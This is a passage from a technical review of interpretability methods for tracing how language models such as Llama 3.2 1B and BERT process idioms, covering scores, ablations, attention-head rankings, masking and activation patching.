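A knockout that uses averages doesn't need a second sentence for comparison. Oh and colleagues replace the outputs at the idiom span with their average over all the idiom sentences, which keeps whatever the idioms have in common. If a head only marked a phrase as an idiom, without distinguishing which one, its average output would still carry that mark, and the knockout could miss the head. Averaging over literal phrases in the same frame would remove the mark.

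### Choosing the score

Sums of probabilities are easy to understand, but they distort the size of effects. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that components add to logits, while probabilities depend on logits exponentially. Adding 2 to a word's logit raises a probability of 0.1% to 0.7%, but a probability of 27% to 73%. Idioms with a middling F before the intervention can therefore dominate the average ΔF over many idioms.

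Probabilities also cannot fall below zero, which hides some components that lower them. Zhang and Nanda tested a head in GPT-2 small that is known to work against the correct name. The correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoring this head could lower it by at most 0.03. The probability fell by 0.022, less than the 0.027 threshold for detecting a component. The logit difference, meaning the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, did detect the head. Similarly, ΔF can hardly reveal a component that suppresses the figurative reading if F is already close to zero, as it may be for a literal paraphrase. ΔL might still reveal it.

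For two lists of words, the natural counterpart of the logit difference is log(F / L). In the worked example above, using natural logarithms, it falls from 0.69 to −0.69 under knockout A and does not change under knockout B. But this score can also be misleading. If the literal words are much more likely than the figurative ones, damage that makes all words more equally likely will raise log(F / L) without restoring the figurative reading. Heimersheim and Nanda give the same warning about logit differences. When metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most, but they recommend computing several metrics and checking the individual answers, which here means F and L.

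Middle-layer similarity needs no word lists and can detect a figurative meaning that has no effect on the next word. But like other comparisons of hidden states, it does not show that later layers use that meaning. It can also miss a component that matters to the idiom but changes the vector in another direction.

A similarity of 0.6 also means little without a baseline. He and colleagues tested this with two-word compounds such as "front man", which they replaced with a true synonym ("representative"), with synonyms of the separate words ("forepart woman") or with a random pair of words of similar frequency ("battlefront serviceman"). They compared the sentences before and after each replacement. Even the random pairs left the sentences highly similar, and more so in longer sentences, where the replaced words make up a smaller share. Their scaled similarity corrects for this:

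scaled similarity = (similarity − random baseline) / (1 − random baseline)

The same correction would help interpret Gomes's scores. If random phrases had a similarity of 0.40 to "That was easy" (an invented figure), the idiom's 0.60 would become 0.33 and the corrupted versions' 0.45 would become 0.08. With a baseline of 0.10, they would become 0.56 and 0.39. With the higher baseline, the corrupted phrases would be almost as far from "easy" as random ones. With the lower baseline, they would keep much of the idiom's similarity, so the swap would have removed less than it seemed to.

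### Traps in the material

Patching between "kick the bucket" and "die" is difficult because the idiom takes up three positions and "die" takes up one, which leaves two positions without a counterpart. Later words also shift, so "because" is the sixth word of one sentence and the fourth of the other. Oh and colleagues patch between idioms and paraphrases, but their paper does not explain how they match positions when the lengths differ. Copying only the last vector of each phrase, for example, would transfer different information than copying one vector to all three positions.

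Many researchers exclude sentence pairs whose token counts differ. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses only single-token replacement words, and for two of its tasks it discards pairs that differ in length. *CircuitKIT* also filters out pairs whose token count changes. The count depends on the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so a pair whose counts match in Gemma may not match in Llama.

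A related difficulty is combining results from idioms of different lengths. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) labels stretches of each sentence by their role, so that "War" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject, and adds up the scores within each stretch. Researchers could label an idiom's verb and noun in this way. However, the method computes scores in each sentence separately before combining them, so it does not determine which vector from "kick the bucket" should replace the one at "die".

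Word frequency can also differ between the two sentences. "Booted" and "pail" are rarer than "kicked" and "bucket", and a model may process rare words differently in any phrase. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of frequency in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They had five language models from the open Pythia family copy a word from earlier in a sequence, varying only how common the words were. The 75 resulting circuits differed between frequency bands and were larger for rarer words. But connections found with one band also worked on the others, so the researchers found no reliable evidence that the models computed anything different. A difference in circuits between a common idiom and a rare corrupted phrase could likewise come from frequency.

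They drew the corrupted words from the same frequency band as the originals, used only lowercase words and matched the bands for word length. These precautions would suit idiom experiments too, but matching single words does not remove differences in phrase frequency, such as the one between "kicked the bucket" and the less frequent "booted the bucket".

Word lists generated by a language model need checking. For "They left him out in the cold because he was a", the figurative list includes "foreign", "black", "disabled" and "minority". For "She was looking for a needle in a haystack because she was a", it includes "woman", "black" and "slave". Oh and colleagues publish these examples and attribute them to stereotypes in the language model. These words also weaken the measurement, because an intervention that affects a stereotype will change F even if it does not change the reading of the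 idiom.

Other words do not suit the reading they are supposed to indicate. The literal list for "They let him off the hook" contains "fish", but also "terrorist", "racist" and "thief", which have little to do with a physical hook. The literal list for "It was out in left field" includes "download". Some entries are only fragments of words. In the list for "He would blow his own horn", "virt" probably stands for "virtuoso", but the score counts every word that begins with that token. Such flaws may average out over 245 idioms, but they make the scores for single idioms unreliable.

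An idiom may also have several figurative senses, as in Oh and colleagues' example "break the ice", which can mean starting a conversation or easing tension. With only one figurative paraphrase, the list may lack words that suit the other sense. An intervention that moves the model from one figurative sense to the other would then lower F and seem to have removed the figurative reading. Oh and colleagues suggest giving words graded labels for several senses in future work. A single meaning sentence has the same weakness, and using one for each sense would reduce it.

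Finally, the model may not know the idiom, and then there is no figurative reading to trace. Completing the idiom's last word, the test behind IDIOMEM, is not enough to show that the model knows what the idiom means. Gomes checks that the idiom sentence is closer to the meaning sentence than the corrupted ones are. In experiments with context, Oh and colleagues keep an idiom only if F is higher after the figurative context than after the literal one, and L is higher after the literal context. They describe no such filter for the idioms without context.

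*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, keeps a pair of prompts only if the original scores above zero and more than 0.5 higher than the corrupted one. This margin ensures that patching has an effect to restore. The results then apply only to idioms that pass, so the number of rejected idioms matters. Selecting idioms by the same score that later measures the effect also favours those that scored high by chance. Researchers can reduce this bias by selecting with one frame ("because he was too") and measuring with another ("because he was so").

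### Checklist for a sentence pair

- The tested model reads the idiom figuratively in this frame. F is clearly higher than for the literal paraphrase, or the idiom sentence is clearly closer to the meaning sentence than the corrupted one is.
- The corrupted sentence is grammatical and plausible, and people no longer see the figurative meaning in it.
- Both sentences have the same number of tokens in the tested model's tokenizer. If they do not, the researcher has decided how to match positions before running the experiment and reports the rule.
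- The replacement word is about as frequent as the original.
- The meaning sentence shares no key word with the idiom.
- A person has removed stereotypes, fragments and words that suit both readings from the word lists.
- The lists or meaning sentences cover each common figurative sense of the idiom.
- Each key word has at least two replacements, and the researcher reports their results separately.
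- The same swap in a literal phrase, such as "piece of bread" to "slice of bread", serves as a control.
- F and L both have room to rise and fall, and the researcher reports each of them as well as their ratio.

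## Switching off layers and attention heads

In their first experiments, Oh and colleagues test which parts of Llama 3.2 1B are needed to interpret an idiom figuratively. They switch off one layer at a time at the idiom's positions and measure how the figurative score F and the literal score L change. They then do the same with single attention heads, and finally insert the outputs of the most important parts into literal sentences.

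### Replacing a layer's output with its average

For attention layer 1 and the sentence "He would kick the bucket because he was so", the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on all the idiom sentences, save what attention layer 1 adds to the residual stream at the idiom span, and compute the average.
2. Run the model on the "kick the bucket" sentence, and put this average in place of the layer's output at "kick", "the" and "bucket". Everything that earlier layers have added stays in the residual stream.
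3. Let the later layers continue from the changed vectors, and read F and L at the final "so".
4. Subtract the original scores to get ΔF and ΔL, and average them over the idioms.

Replacing a head's output with its average over several idioms keeps whatever the idioms have in common, while replacing it with zero removes that too. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, also points out this difference. In an invented example, a head's output is (4, 3) for "kick the bucket", (4, −1) for "spill the beans" and (4, −2) for "break the ice", so the average is (4, 0). Later layers might use the first entry to recognize that the phrase is an idiom and the second to identify which one. Replacing (4, 3) with the average removes only the information about which idiom it is.

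Replacing a head's output with zeros or with an average sometimes gives similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. The score fell by 41 points with zeros and by 36 with averages. That five-point difference is close to the variation in the drops between samples of the test questions, which was about six points.

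In other cases the replacement value causes most of the damage. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a knockout can harm a model: deletion, which removes information the model needs, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing can make later layers treat the input as a different one, or give them a combination of values that never occurred in training. To reduce it, Li and Janson searched for the constant that did the least damage, using the task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing the output with zero and 33% as much as replacing it with its average. All three constants delete the same information about the input, so about two thirds of the damage from the average came from spoofing.

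A large ΔF after a knockout is therefore only an upper limit on how much information about the idiom the layer supplied, at least where no other component compensates for the loss.

### The early layers

In sentences without context, the effects are concentrated in layers 0 to 3 of the model's 16. Knocking out attention layer 1 lowers the probability of the figurative words (F) by 0.30 and raises that of the literal words (L) by 0.16. The other 0.14 goes to words on neither list. After layer 4, knocking out attention or MLP layers has almost no effect.

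An earlier version of the paper, *Tug-of-war between idiom's figurative and literal meanings in LLMs* (2025), used only 110 of the 245 idioms. It kept an idiom if the model gave the figurative words more probability than the literal ones after the idiom sentence, and if each paraphrase made its own words the more probable ones. Switching off attention layer 1 gave a ΔF of −0.36 and a ΔL of +0.43, and switching off MLP layers 0 to 2 gave a ΔF between −0.57 and −0.25. The effects are therefore concentrated in early layers with and without the filter, but the size of the shift towards literal words differs a lot.

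Oh and colleagues interpret the results to mean that early attention layers bring the idiom's words together and early MLP layers turn the combination into a figurative meaning. This fits the architecture, since only attention can move information between positions. But the fact that both knockouts lower F does not by itself show that one kind of layer prepares the input for the other.

Knocking out a later layer at the idiom span removes only what that layer newly adds there. The results of layers 0 to 3 remain in the residual stream, where later tokens can still read them. The near-zero effects in later layers therefore do not support the earlier version's conclusion that later tokens no longer use the vectors at the idiom span. In the same version, Oh and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the idiom, and L fell when they did so in layers 11 and 13, so some information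 must still have been flowing from the idiom in those layers.

Early layers might matter for all phrases, not just idioms, so Oh and colleagues repeated the knockouts on the paraphrases. They measured F for the figurative paraphrase ("He would die") and L for the literal one ("He would kick the container"). The knockouts had less effect on the paraphrases than on the idioms, except in layer 0, where the knockout damaged all the sentences. In the earlier version, the largest drop for a paraphrase in MLP layers 1 and 2 was 0.11, compared with 0.36 for the idioms. For the early attention layers, the figures were 0.08 and 0.36.

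This is good evidence that layers 1 and 2 contribute more to processing idioms than to processing these paraphrases, but weaker evidence that they do something only idioms need. "Die" is a single word whose vector already contains its meaning before layer 0, so the model doesn't need to combine words to get it. The literal paraphrase has several words, but the model can probably infer "angry" from "kick" alone. The meaning of a fixed phrase such as a name also depends on several words together, so switching off these layers might affect it as much as an idiom.

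Oh and colleagues also repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and on the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They draw conclusions about autoregressive transformers in general (models that predict text from left to right), and including Qwen helps support this because it comes from a different model family. But they present the repeats as charts with one sentence of discussion and no effect sizes in the text. "Early" also covers a different share of each model, since layers 0 to 3 are a quarter of Llama 3.2 1B but only an eighth of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

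### Ranking single heads

Llama 3.2 1B has 512 attention heads, 32 in each layer. Oh and colleagues switch them off one at a time at the idiom span to look for "idiomatic heads", whose removal lowers F and raises L. Gomes uses a similar name, "Idiom Heads", for heads found in Gemma 2 with a different method.

They use a bootstrap to check that a head's effect does not depend on a few idioms. They resample the original idioms with replacement 1,000 times and recompute the head's average effect each time. The spread of these averages gives a 95% confidence interval. They then rank the heads separately by how much F falls and how much L rises, and select 20 that rank high on both lists.

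Of the 20 heads, 18 are in layers 0 to 3. These layers contain a quarter of all heads, so a random selection would have about five there. The other two are in layers 4 and 9. The head in layer 9 is surprising because knocking out the whole attention layer there has almost no effect. Another head in that layer may cancel it out. The earlier version also lists 20 heads with the opposite effect, whose removal raises F and lowers L, and one of them is in layer 9. Alternatively, the layer 9 head may have little effect and be listed only because the list has a fixed length of 20.

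Of the 20 heads with the opposite effect, 14 are also in layers 0 to 3. The early layers therefore contain heads that favour each reading, and their effects partly cancel out when a whole layer is switched off.

At least six of the idiomatic heads are in layer 0, where a head can read only the vectors of single tokens. Such a head can record at the "bucket" position that "kick" came earlier. The model needs this information to process the idiom, but the head might do the same at "ball" in "kick the ball". The label "idiomatic head" describes the effect of removing the head while the model processes these sentences, and may not describe the head's function.

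A bootstrap also does not replace a test on new idioms. The heads that rank highest on one set of sentences do so partly by chance, so their measured effects on that set will be somewhat too large. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, avoided this problem by choosing heads with one half of the examples and measuring their effects on the other half. The study tested GPT-2 small on copying a word from earlier in a sequence. Switching off the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.41 in the second half, compared with 0.05 for random heads from the same layers.

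Yet Huang did not find good evidence that these heads were specific to copying. The difference between their effects on copying and on arithmetic was 0.14, and 7.8% of random selections of heads produced a difference at least as large. In a larger repeat, the difference shrank to 0.06 and the share rose to 27%. A set of heads can therefore pass a strict test of importance but fail a test of specificity. A comparable test for idioms would measure the effects of the same 20 heads on ordinary phrases and on a task unrelated to phrases.

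Huang also warns of a programming error. One output matrix mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so zeroing part of the result removes a mixture of contributions from every head. When Huang compared this faulty method with the correct one, the heads' effects were almost uncorrelated (0.06), and the two lists of the five heads with the largest effects had no head in common.

### Inserting the components into literal sentences

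The knockouts show which components the figurative reading depends on. To test whether these components can also produce it, Oh and colleagues save the outputs of the idiomatic heads and the early MLP layers from an idiom sentence, then insert those outputs into the same components while the model reads the literal paraphrase. In the earlier version, they state that the paraphrase has the same number of tokens as the idiom it replaces. For example, "kick the container" has one word for each word of "kick the bucket".

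The insertion raised F by 0.17 on average and lowered L by 0.29. Inserting randomly chosen heads and MLP layers had effects near zero. The standard deviations, 0.49 for ΔF and 0.58 for ΔL, are much larger than the averages. The calculations below assume that they describe the spread over 245 idioms:

| | Average | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the average | Idioms with the opposite effect, if the values follow a bell curve |
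|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔF | +0.17 | 0.49 | +0.11 to +0.23 | 36% |
| ΔL | −0.29 | 0.58 | −0.36 to −0.22 | 31% |

The interval is narrow because the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of idioms (0.49 / √245 = 0.03). The average effect is therefore clearly above zero, but the direction of the effect for a single idiom is far from certain.

The values need not follow a bell curve. The same average and standard deviation would result if F rose by 0.8 for 34% of the idioms, fell by 0.5 for 20% and stayed the same for the other 46%. But F must have moved in the wrong direction for some idioms, whatever the distribution. If F never fell, every ΔF would be between 0 and 1, and the largest possible standard deviation with an average of 0.17 would be √(0.17 × 0.83) = 0.38, which is below the reported 0.49. The same argument shows that L must have risen for some idioms.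 Results for each idiom would show whether the insertion fails for idioms that the model doesn't know, or for those with poor word lists.

The experiment also inserts the outputs of heads and MLP layers together, so it does not show that the heads alone can produce the figurative reading. The output of an early MLP layer may already contain the combination of "kick" and "bucket", and inserting that output could be enough. Separate runs with only the heads and only the MLP layers would show whether either is sufficient.

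The random control is weaker than it looks because 16 of the 20 random heads that Oh and colleagues list are in layer 4 or later, where knocking out even a whole layer at the idiom span has almost no effect. Knocking out those heads would probably have little effect whether or not the idiomatic heads were special. A fairer control would draw random non-idiomatic heads from the same layers as the idiomatic heads.

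A control that uses random heads would need many draws. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), Kadir and Sonntag steered the attention of sets of 100 heads in a model that reads images and text. On a score where higher means better control over the answer, single random sets from the same layers ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so a researcher with only one set could have reached almost any conclusion. None of the 12 sets they had selected for their attention patterns did significantly better than the random ones. When they instead blocked the heads from reading the image, two of the selected sets did more damage than any of the 250 random sets. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) also repeats its control ten times, with heads from the same layers.

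The insertion test results changed considerably between the two versions of the idiom paper. In the earlier version, inserting the selected components gave a ΔF of +0.51 and a ΔL of −0.92, while random components gave +0.07 and −1.83. Random components lowered the literal score twice as much as the selected ones. Oh and colleagues suggested that the literal reading depends on many scattered heads. But L is a sum of probabilities and cannot fall by more than 1, so −1.83 cannot be a change in L as they define it. The figures must be on another scale, so they are not directly comparable with the published ones.

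### Does a rise in L show suppression?

Oh and colleagues conclude that the early layers and idiomatic heads retrieve the figurative reading while suppressing the literal one. The evidence for suppression is mainly that L rises after a knockout, but L can also rise when nothing was suppressing it.

One reason is that probabilities must add up to 1. In the example below, each weight is a sum of exponentiated logits, and the knockout reduces only the weight of the figurative words:

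| Words (all numbers invented) | Weight before | Probability before | Weight after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative list | 40 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.14 |
| Literal list | 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.14 |
| All other words | 50 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.71 |

L rises by 0.04 although the model's support for the literal words has not changed. The fall in F and the rise in L are therefore not independent signs of an idiomatic head, so ranking heads by both partly counts the same effect twice.

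This effect has a limit. If the knockout changes only the figurative words, the literal words gain a share of the lost probability equal to their share of everything outside the figurative list:

ΔL = −ΔF × L / (1 − F)

In the example, that share is 10/60, or 17%. For attention layer 1, the published figures would require an average share of 0.16 / 0.30, or 53%. That is a large share for 20 words, so the knockout probably also raised the literal words relative to other words. The earlier version's figures are stronger evidence of this. L rose by 0.43 but F fell by only 0.36, so, if these are probabilities, part of the rise in L must have come from words on neither list. Reporting the values of F and L from before the knockout would make the check exact.

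Even a real gain for the literal words does not show that the head suppresses the literal reading. Replacing the head's output with its average erases the information it carries about which idiom the sentence contains, but the vectors for "kick" and "bucket" are still in the residual stream. Later layers may combine these words as they would in any literal phrase and predict "angry" or "mad". In that case, the head only supplied the figurative meaning, and the model defaults to the literal reading without it.

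If a head sent the same signal against literal readings for every idiom, replacing its output with the average would preserve that signal, so L should not rise. Any suppression that the knockout reveals must therefore vary from idiom to idiom, for instance by lowering "angry" and "mad" specifically for "kick the bucket". Replacing the output with zeros could reveal a general signal, but spoofing would make the results harder to interpret.

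The insertion test does not distinguish between the explanations either. The literal words lose more (L falls by 0.29) than the figurative words gain (F rises by 0.17). But inserting outputs from the idiom sentence also removes the literal sentence's own outputs, which may have carried information about the container. Inserting the average into the literal sentence would show how much of the fall in L comes from this removal.

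### Measuring what a head writes

A head's output would give more direct evidence of suppression. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small that lowers the logits of words it attends to. To test this description, it removed everything the head did except the proposed mechanism. One part of the test kept only the component of the head's output that pointed against the attended word. An equivalent test for idioms would check whether a head's output points against "angry" and "mad", and whether that component alone is enough to keep L low.

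Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) developed a way to rank heads by what they write in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. Here "non-literal" means that the model has to infer an answer from a passage and cannot copy it, so the term does not refer to figurative language. The score for reading from position j is

contribution = u · (a × W v)

where v is the value vector at position j, a is the attention weight, W is the head's output matrix and u is the output vector of the correct word. A positive result raises that word's logit and a negative one lowers it. Gema and colleagues add up the contributions from the relevant passage and subtract those from the rest of the text, adjusted for length.

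Researchers tested the ranking by replacing the outputs of attention heads with their averages. On Qwen3-8B, doing this to the top 50 heads reduced an answer-quality score from 0.401 to zero. Doing it to the top 50 from the best earlier method, which is based on where heads attend, left the score at 0.292. For idioms, researchers could compute how much each head contributes from the idiom span to each word on the figurative and literal lists. A head that both raises "old" and lowers "angry" would be a much better candidate for suppression than one that only raises "old".

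The method would still be a complement to knockouts. The formula assumes that only what a head adds directly to the final prediction matters, which is more accurate near the output. Most of the idiomatic heads are in layers 0 to 3. The knockouts change their output at the idiom span, but the model predicts the next word at "so". That output can reach the prediction only through later attention heads, so an early head could have a low score and still be important. A large contribution does not prove importance either, because Gema and colleagues also knocked out heads that contributed strongly to the correct word from outside the relevant passage, and the answers hardly got worse.

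## Finding which token positions carry the reading

The knockouts of layers and heads apply to all the words of an idiom at once, so they do not show which words the figurative reading depends on. They also do not show which positions carry that reading from the end of the idiom to the point, several tokens later, where the model predicts the next word. Researchers test the idiom's words by hiding them from the model, and the later positions by patching them one at a time.

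### Hiding one word at a time

The simplest test hides one word of the idiom and measures how far the figurative score F falls. BERT has a mask token because it was trained to predict hidden words. GPT-2 and Llama have none, so experimenters need a substitute such as the padding token. They can also avoid a blank by swapping in a similar word, as Gomes does with "slice" for "piece".

Hiding single words gives misleading totals when the words matter only in combination. In this invented example, F depends on which words of "kick the bucket" the model can see:

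| Visible words (all numbers invented) | F |
|---|---|
| none | 0.04 |
| kick | 0.06 |
| the | 0.04 |
| bucket | 0.08 |
| kick, the | 0.06 |
| kick, bucket | 0.34 |
| the, bucket | 0.08 |
| kick, the, bucket | 0.40 |

Hiding "kick" lowers F by 0.32, hiding "bucket" by 0.34, and hiding "the" by 0.06. These add up to 0.72, but the whole idiom raises F by only 0.36. The total is too high because most of the effect depends on both "kick" and "bucket", so the test counts it once for each word.

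Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the effect without counting anything twice. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all subsets S of the other words:

φ(i) = Σ over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S with i) − v(S))

Here n is the number of words and v(S) is the score when only the words in S are visible. The weights are what one gets by revealing the words in every possible order and averaging. With three words, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it contains one word and 1/3 when it contains two. For "kick", this gives:

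φ(kick) = 1/3 × 0.02 + 1/6 × 0.02 + 1/6 × 0.26 + 1/3 × 0.32 = 0.16

The same calculation gives 0.18 for "bucket" and 0.02 for "the", and the three values add up to 0.36. Longer phrases take more computation because the number of subsets doubles with each added word, from 8 for three words to 1,024 for ten.

Shapley values still do not show whether "kick" and "bucket" work separately or together. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured this with an interaction score for pairs of tokens. In the example, it compares the effect of hiding both words with the effects of hiding each:

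interaction = |v(all) − v(without kick) − v(without bucket) + v(without both)| / v(all)

This is |0.40 − 0.08 − 0.06 + 0.04| / 0.40, or 0.75. If the two words' contributions were additive, it would be 0. Singhvi and colleagues applied the same idea to the models' whole output vectors, using text from Wikipedia.

They compared pairs of tokens inside multiword expressions, which include idioms, with other pairs the same distance apart. In BERT, tokens in the same expression interacted more strongly at every distance. In GPT-2, they did so only when the two tokens were further apart and the predicted word was further away. The GPT-2 result is more relevant to the patching experiments because GPT-2, like Llama, processes text from left to right. However, tokens that form a unit do not always interact strongly. In BERT, pieces of a single word interacted less than average, probably because each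 piece is easy to predict from the others.

### Masking experiments on BERT

In *Finding BERT's Idiomatic Key*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2021) asked which part of a sentence indicates that a phrase is figurative. They used sentences with verb-noun phrases such as "blow the whistle", half figurative and half literal. They averaged BERT's final-layer vectors over each sentence and trained a small classifier to score figurative sentences near 1 and literal ones near 0. Without retraining the classifier, they then hid either the two words of the phrase or two random words elsewhere.

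| What they hid | Figurative sentences | Literal sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| The phrase | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Two other words | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher conclude that the information is mainly in the phrase, with some in the surrounding words. This is true per word, but hiding the phrase shrinks the gap between figurative and literal sentences only from 0.68 to 0.55, leaving about four fifths of it. The rest of the sentence must therefore contain most of what the classifier needs, even though any two of its words matter little.

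In another version, they let BERT read the phrase but left its vectors out of the average. The scores hardly changed (0.83 and 0.19), because the vectors of the other words already contained information about the phrase. So by the last layer, information about a word can be found at the positions of other words.

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher also warn that when a figurative phrase does not fit its surroundings, the classifier may be responding to a disruption like the one a missing word causes. The topic of the sentence is another possible cue. *Topic Aware Probing* (2024), a follow-up, suggests based on the 2021 result that topic may be the main information BERT encodes about idioms.

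In *Shapley Idioms*, Nedumpozhimana, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) applied Shapley values to the same kind of classifier, but calculated them for whole idioms instead of words. An idiom's Shapley value was the average improvement in the classifier from adding that idiom's sentences to the training data. Training a classifier on every subset of the 26 idioms would have taken 67 million runs, so they estimated the values from 520 runs. The values ranged from 0.020 for "see stars" to 0.053 for "blow the whistle", on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

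An idiom's value correlated strongly (0.86) with how well a classifier trained on that idiom alone recognised figurative uses of the others. It correlated only weakly (0.20) with how fixed the idiom's wording is. These values help in choosing training data, but they don't show which words within an idiom matter. Each value rests on ten comparisons between classifiers trained with and without the idiom, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

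### A masking measure of decomposability

*Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* returned to single words to measure decomposability, the degree to which an idiom's words contribute to its figurative meaning. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the similarity between BERT's vector for a sentence with the idiom and its vector for the same sentence with a figurative paraphrase.
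2. Mask one word of the idiom and compute the similarity again. The word's contribution is the size of the change, whether the similarity rises or falls.
3. Repeat this for the other words and combine the contributions, for example by adding them.

Two worked examples in the study show how hard the result is to interpret. It introduces "rule of thumb" as the less decomposable idiom and "food for thought" as the more decomposable one, but the scores come out the other way round:

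| Idiom | Contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| rule of thumb | rule 0.077, of 0.066, thumb 0.067 | 0.210 |
| food for thought | food 0.008, for 0.011, thought 0.014 | 0.032 |

"Of" contributes as much as "thumb", although it adds hardly anything to the meaning "general principle", so the measure may partly reflect how much any missing word disturbs the sentence. The sentence with "food for thought" is also much longer (30 words against 18), so one masked word is a smaller share of it.

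Across 90 idioms, the scores correlated only weakly with human ratings of decomposability (0.24, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.40). This was the best result among many combinations of model, layer and formula, and selecting the best result tends to exaggerate the correlation.

Linguists have long expected decomposable idioms to allow more grammatical variation. For example, "the question was popped by him" keeps its figurative meaning, while "the bucket was kicked by him" loses it. The study found no such relationship for human ratings. For the model's scores, the correlation was slightly negative overall (at most −0.16) and close to zero for idioms built around a verb, where the theory should work best.

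The study also tested whether experience with an idiom explains its decomposability. Neither familiarity (how often people say they meet the idiom) nor predictability (how easily one can guess the last word from the others) had a significant effect on the human ratings, and predictability had no significant effect on the model's scores either. People rated idioms as less decomposable when they were more frequent in a large collection of web text, and one version of BERT showed the same effect. The study takes this as support for the view that speakers and models store common idioms whole. The other models showed no significant effect of frequency, so the evidence from models is weak.

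To see how representations of idioms develop during training, the study followed two versions of OLMo, an open left-to-right model with seven billion parameters, through 100 checkpoints each. Idioms with higher decomposability scores had vectors slightly closer to those of their paraphrases, with similarity increasing by about 0.01 for each standard deviation in the score. This difference shrank during training, as did the effects of frequency and predictability.

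The decomposability scores in this analysis came from BERT, because the measure needs a model that reads in both directions. In a left-to-right model, masking "thumb" in "rule of thumb" does not change the vector at "rule", so the measure cannot be applied unchanged to Llama or Gemma.

A more basic limit of masking an input word is that it doesn't show where the model combines the idiom's words, because it removes the word from every layer and from every position that would have attended to it. Suppose that masking "kick" lowers F by 0.32. The same drop could occur if an early attention head copied "kick" to the "bucket" position, where an MLP layer combined the two words, or if the final "so" attended to "kick" and "bucket" separately in a late layer.

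### A grid of positions and layers

To distinguish these cases, an experimenter can patch the hidden state at one position after one layer, record the score, and repeat this for every position and layer to produce a grid of scores.

"He would kick the bucket because he was so" has nine token positions, and Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers. Patching every position at every layer takes 9 × 16 = 144 runs, plus one ordinary run each for this sentence and the comparison sentence, for a total of 146. At that rate, 245 idioms would take about 36,000 runs, which is feasible for a small model. Some of these runs are unnecessary. If the comparison sentence is "He would lift the bucket because he was so", the vectors at "He" and "would" are identical in both sentences, so patching them changes nothing. After the last layer, only the vector at the final "so" can affect the prediction.

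The grid below shows what such an experiment might produce. Each number is the share of the gap in F that closes when the experimenter copies one vector from the "kick" sentence into the "lift" sentence.

| Position (all numbers invented) | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kick / lift | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
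| bucket | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| because | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 |
| he | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| was | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| so | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1 |

The large values move to later token positions in later layers. At layer 0, patching the verb's position alone almost restores the figurative reading. By layer 3, patching the "bucket" position is more effective, so attention heads have probably moved information about the verb there. The information then appears at "because" and finally at "so".

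The value at "bucket" drops from 0.65 to 0.40 between layers 3 and 6 because later positions have begun to read from it. A patch after layer 6 cannot change what layers 4 to 6 have already copied elsewhere, so the value can fall even if the vector still holds its information. A high value at one layer may reflect what earlier layers did, since the hidden state contains everything they added. The values in a column need not add up to 1, because two positions may hold copies of the same information or may only have an effect together.

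Such a grid tests sufficiency. Copying vectors from the "lift" sentence into the "kick" sentence would test whether the model needs each one.

### Following the reading to "because"

Oh and colleagues concentrated on one row of such a grid, the one for the word "because" after the idiom. They chose it after comparing the hidden states at four positions with the meanings of the two paraphrases. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, Gomes found most of the computation on the idiom's last token.

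A hidden state in Llama is not directly comparable with a vector for "die" from another model, because the two models use their dimensions differently. Oh and colleagues therefore compared neighbourhoods. They used a separate model, BGE M3, to turn the meaning part of each paraphrase, such as "die" or "kick the container", into a vector. The alignment measure then tests whether idioms that are close together in Llama's hidden states also have paraphrases that are close together:

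alignment = average over idioms i of |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

N(i) is the set of the k idioms whose hidden states are closest to that of idiom i, and M(i) is the set of the k idioms whose paraphrases are closest to the paraphrase of i. In an invented example with k = 3, the hidden state for "kick the bucket" has "bite the dust", "give up the ghost" and "hit the roof" as its nearest neighbours. If only the first two are also among the three nearest by figurative paraphrase, the overlap is 2/3. If only "hit the roof" is among the three nearest by literal paraphrase, that overlap is 1/3.

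At "because", alignment with the figurative paraphrases overtook alignment with the literal ones after layer 4. Oh and colleagues infer that the model begins to favour the figurative reading at this token. However, many literal paraphrases are odd, such as "arch spine backwards" for "bend over backwards", and BGE M3 may place them less consistently than ordinary phrases such as "make extra efforts", which would bias the comparison. Like other comparisons of hidden states, alignment also does not show whether the model uses the information the comparison detects.

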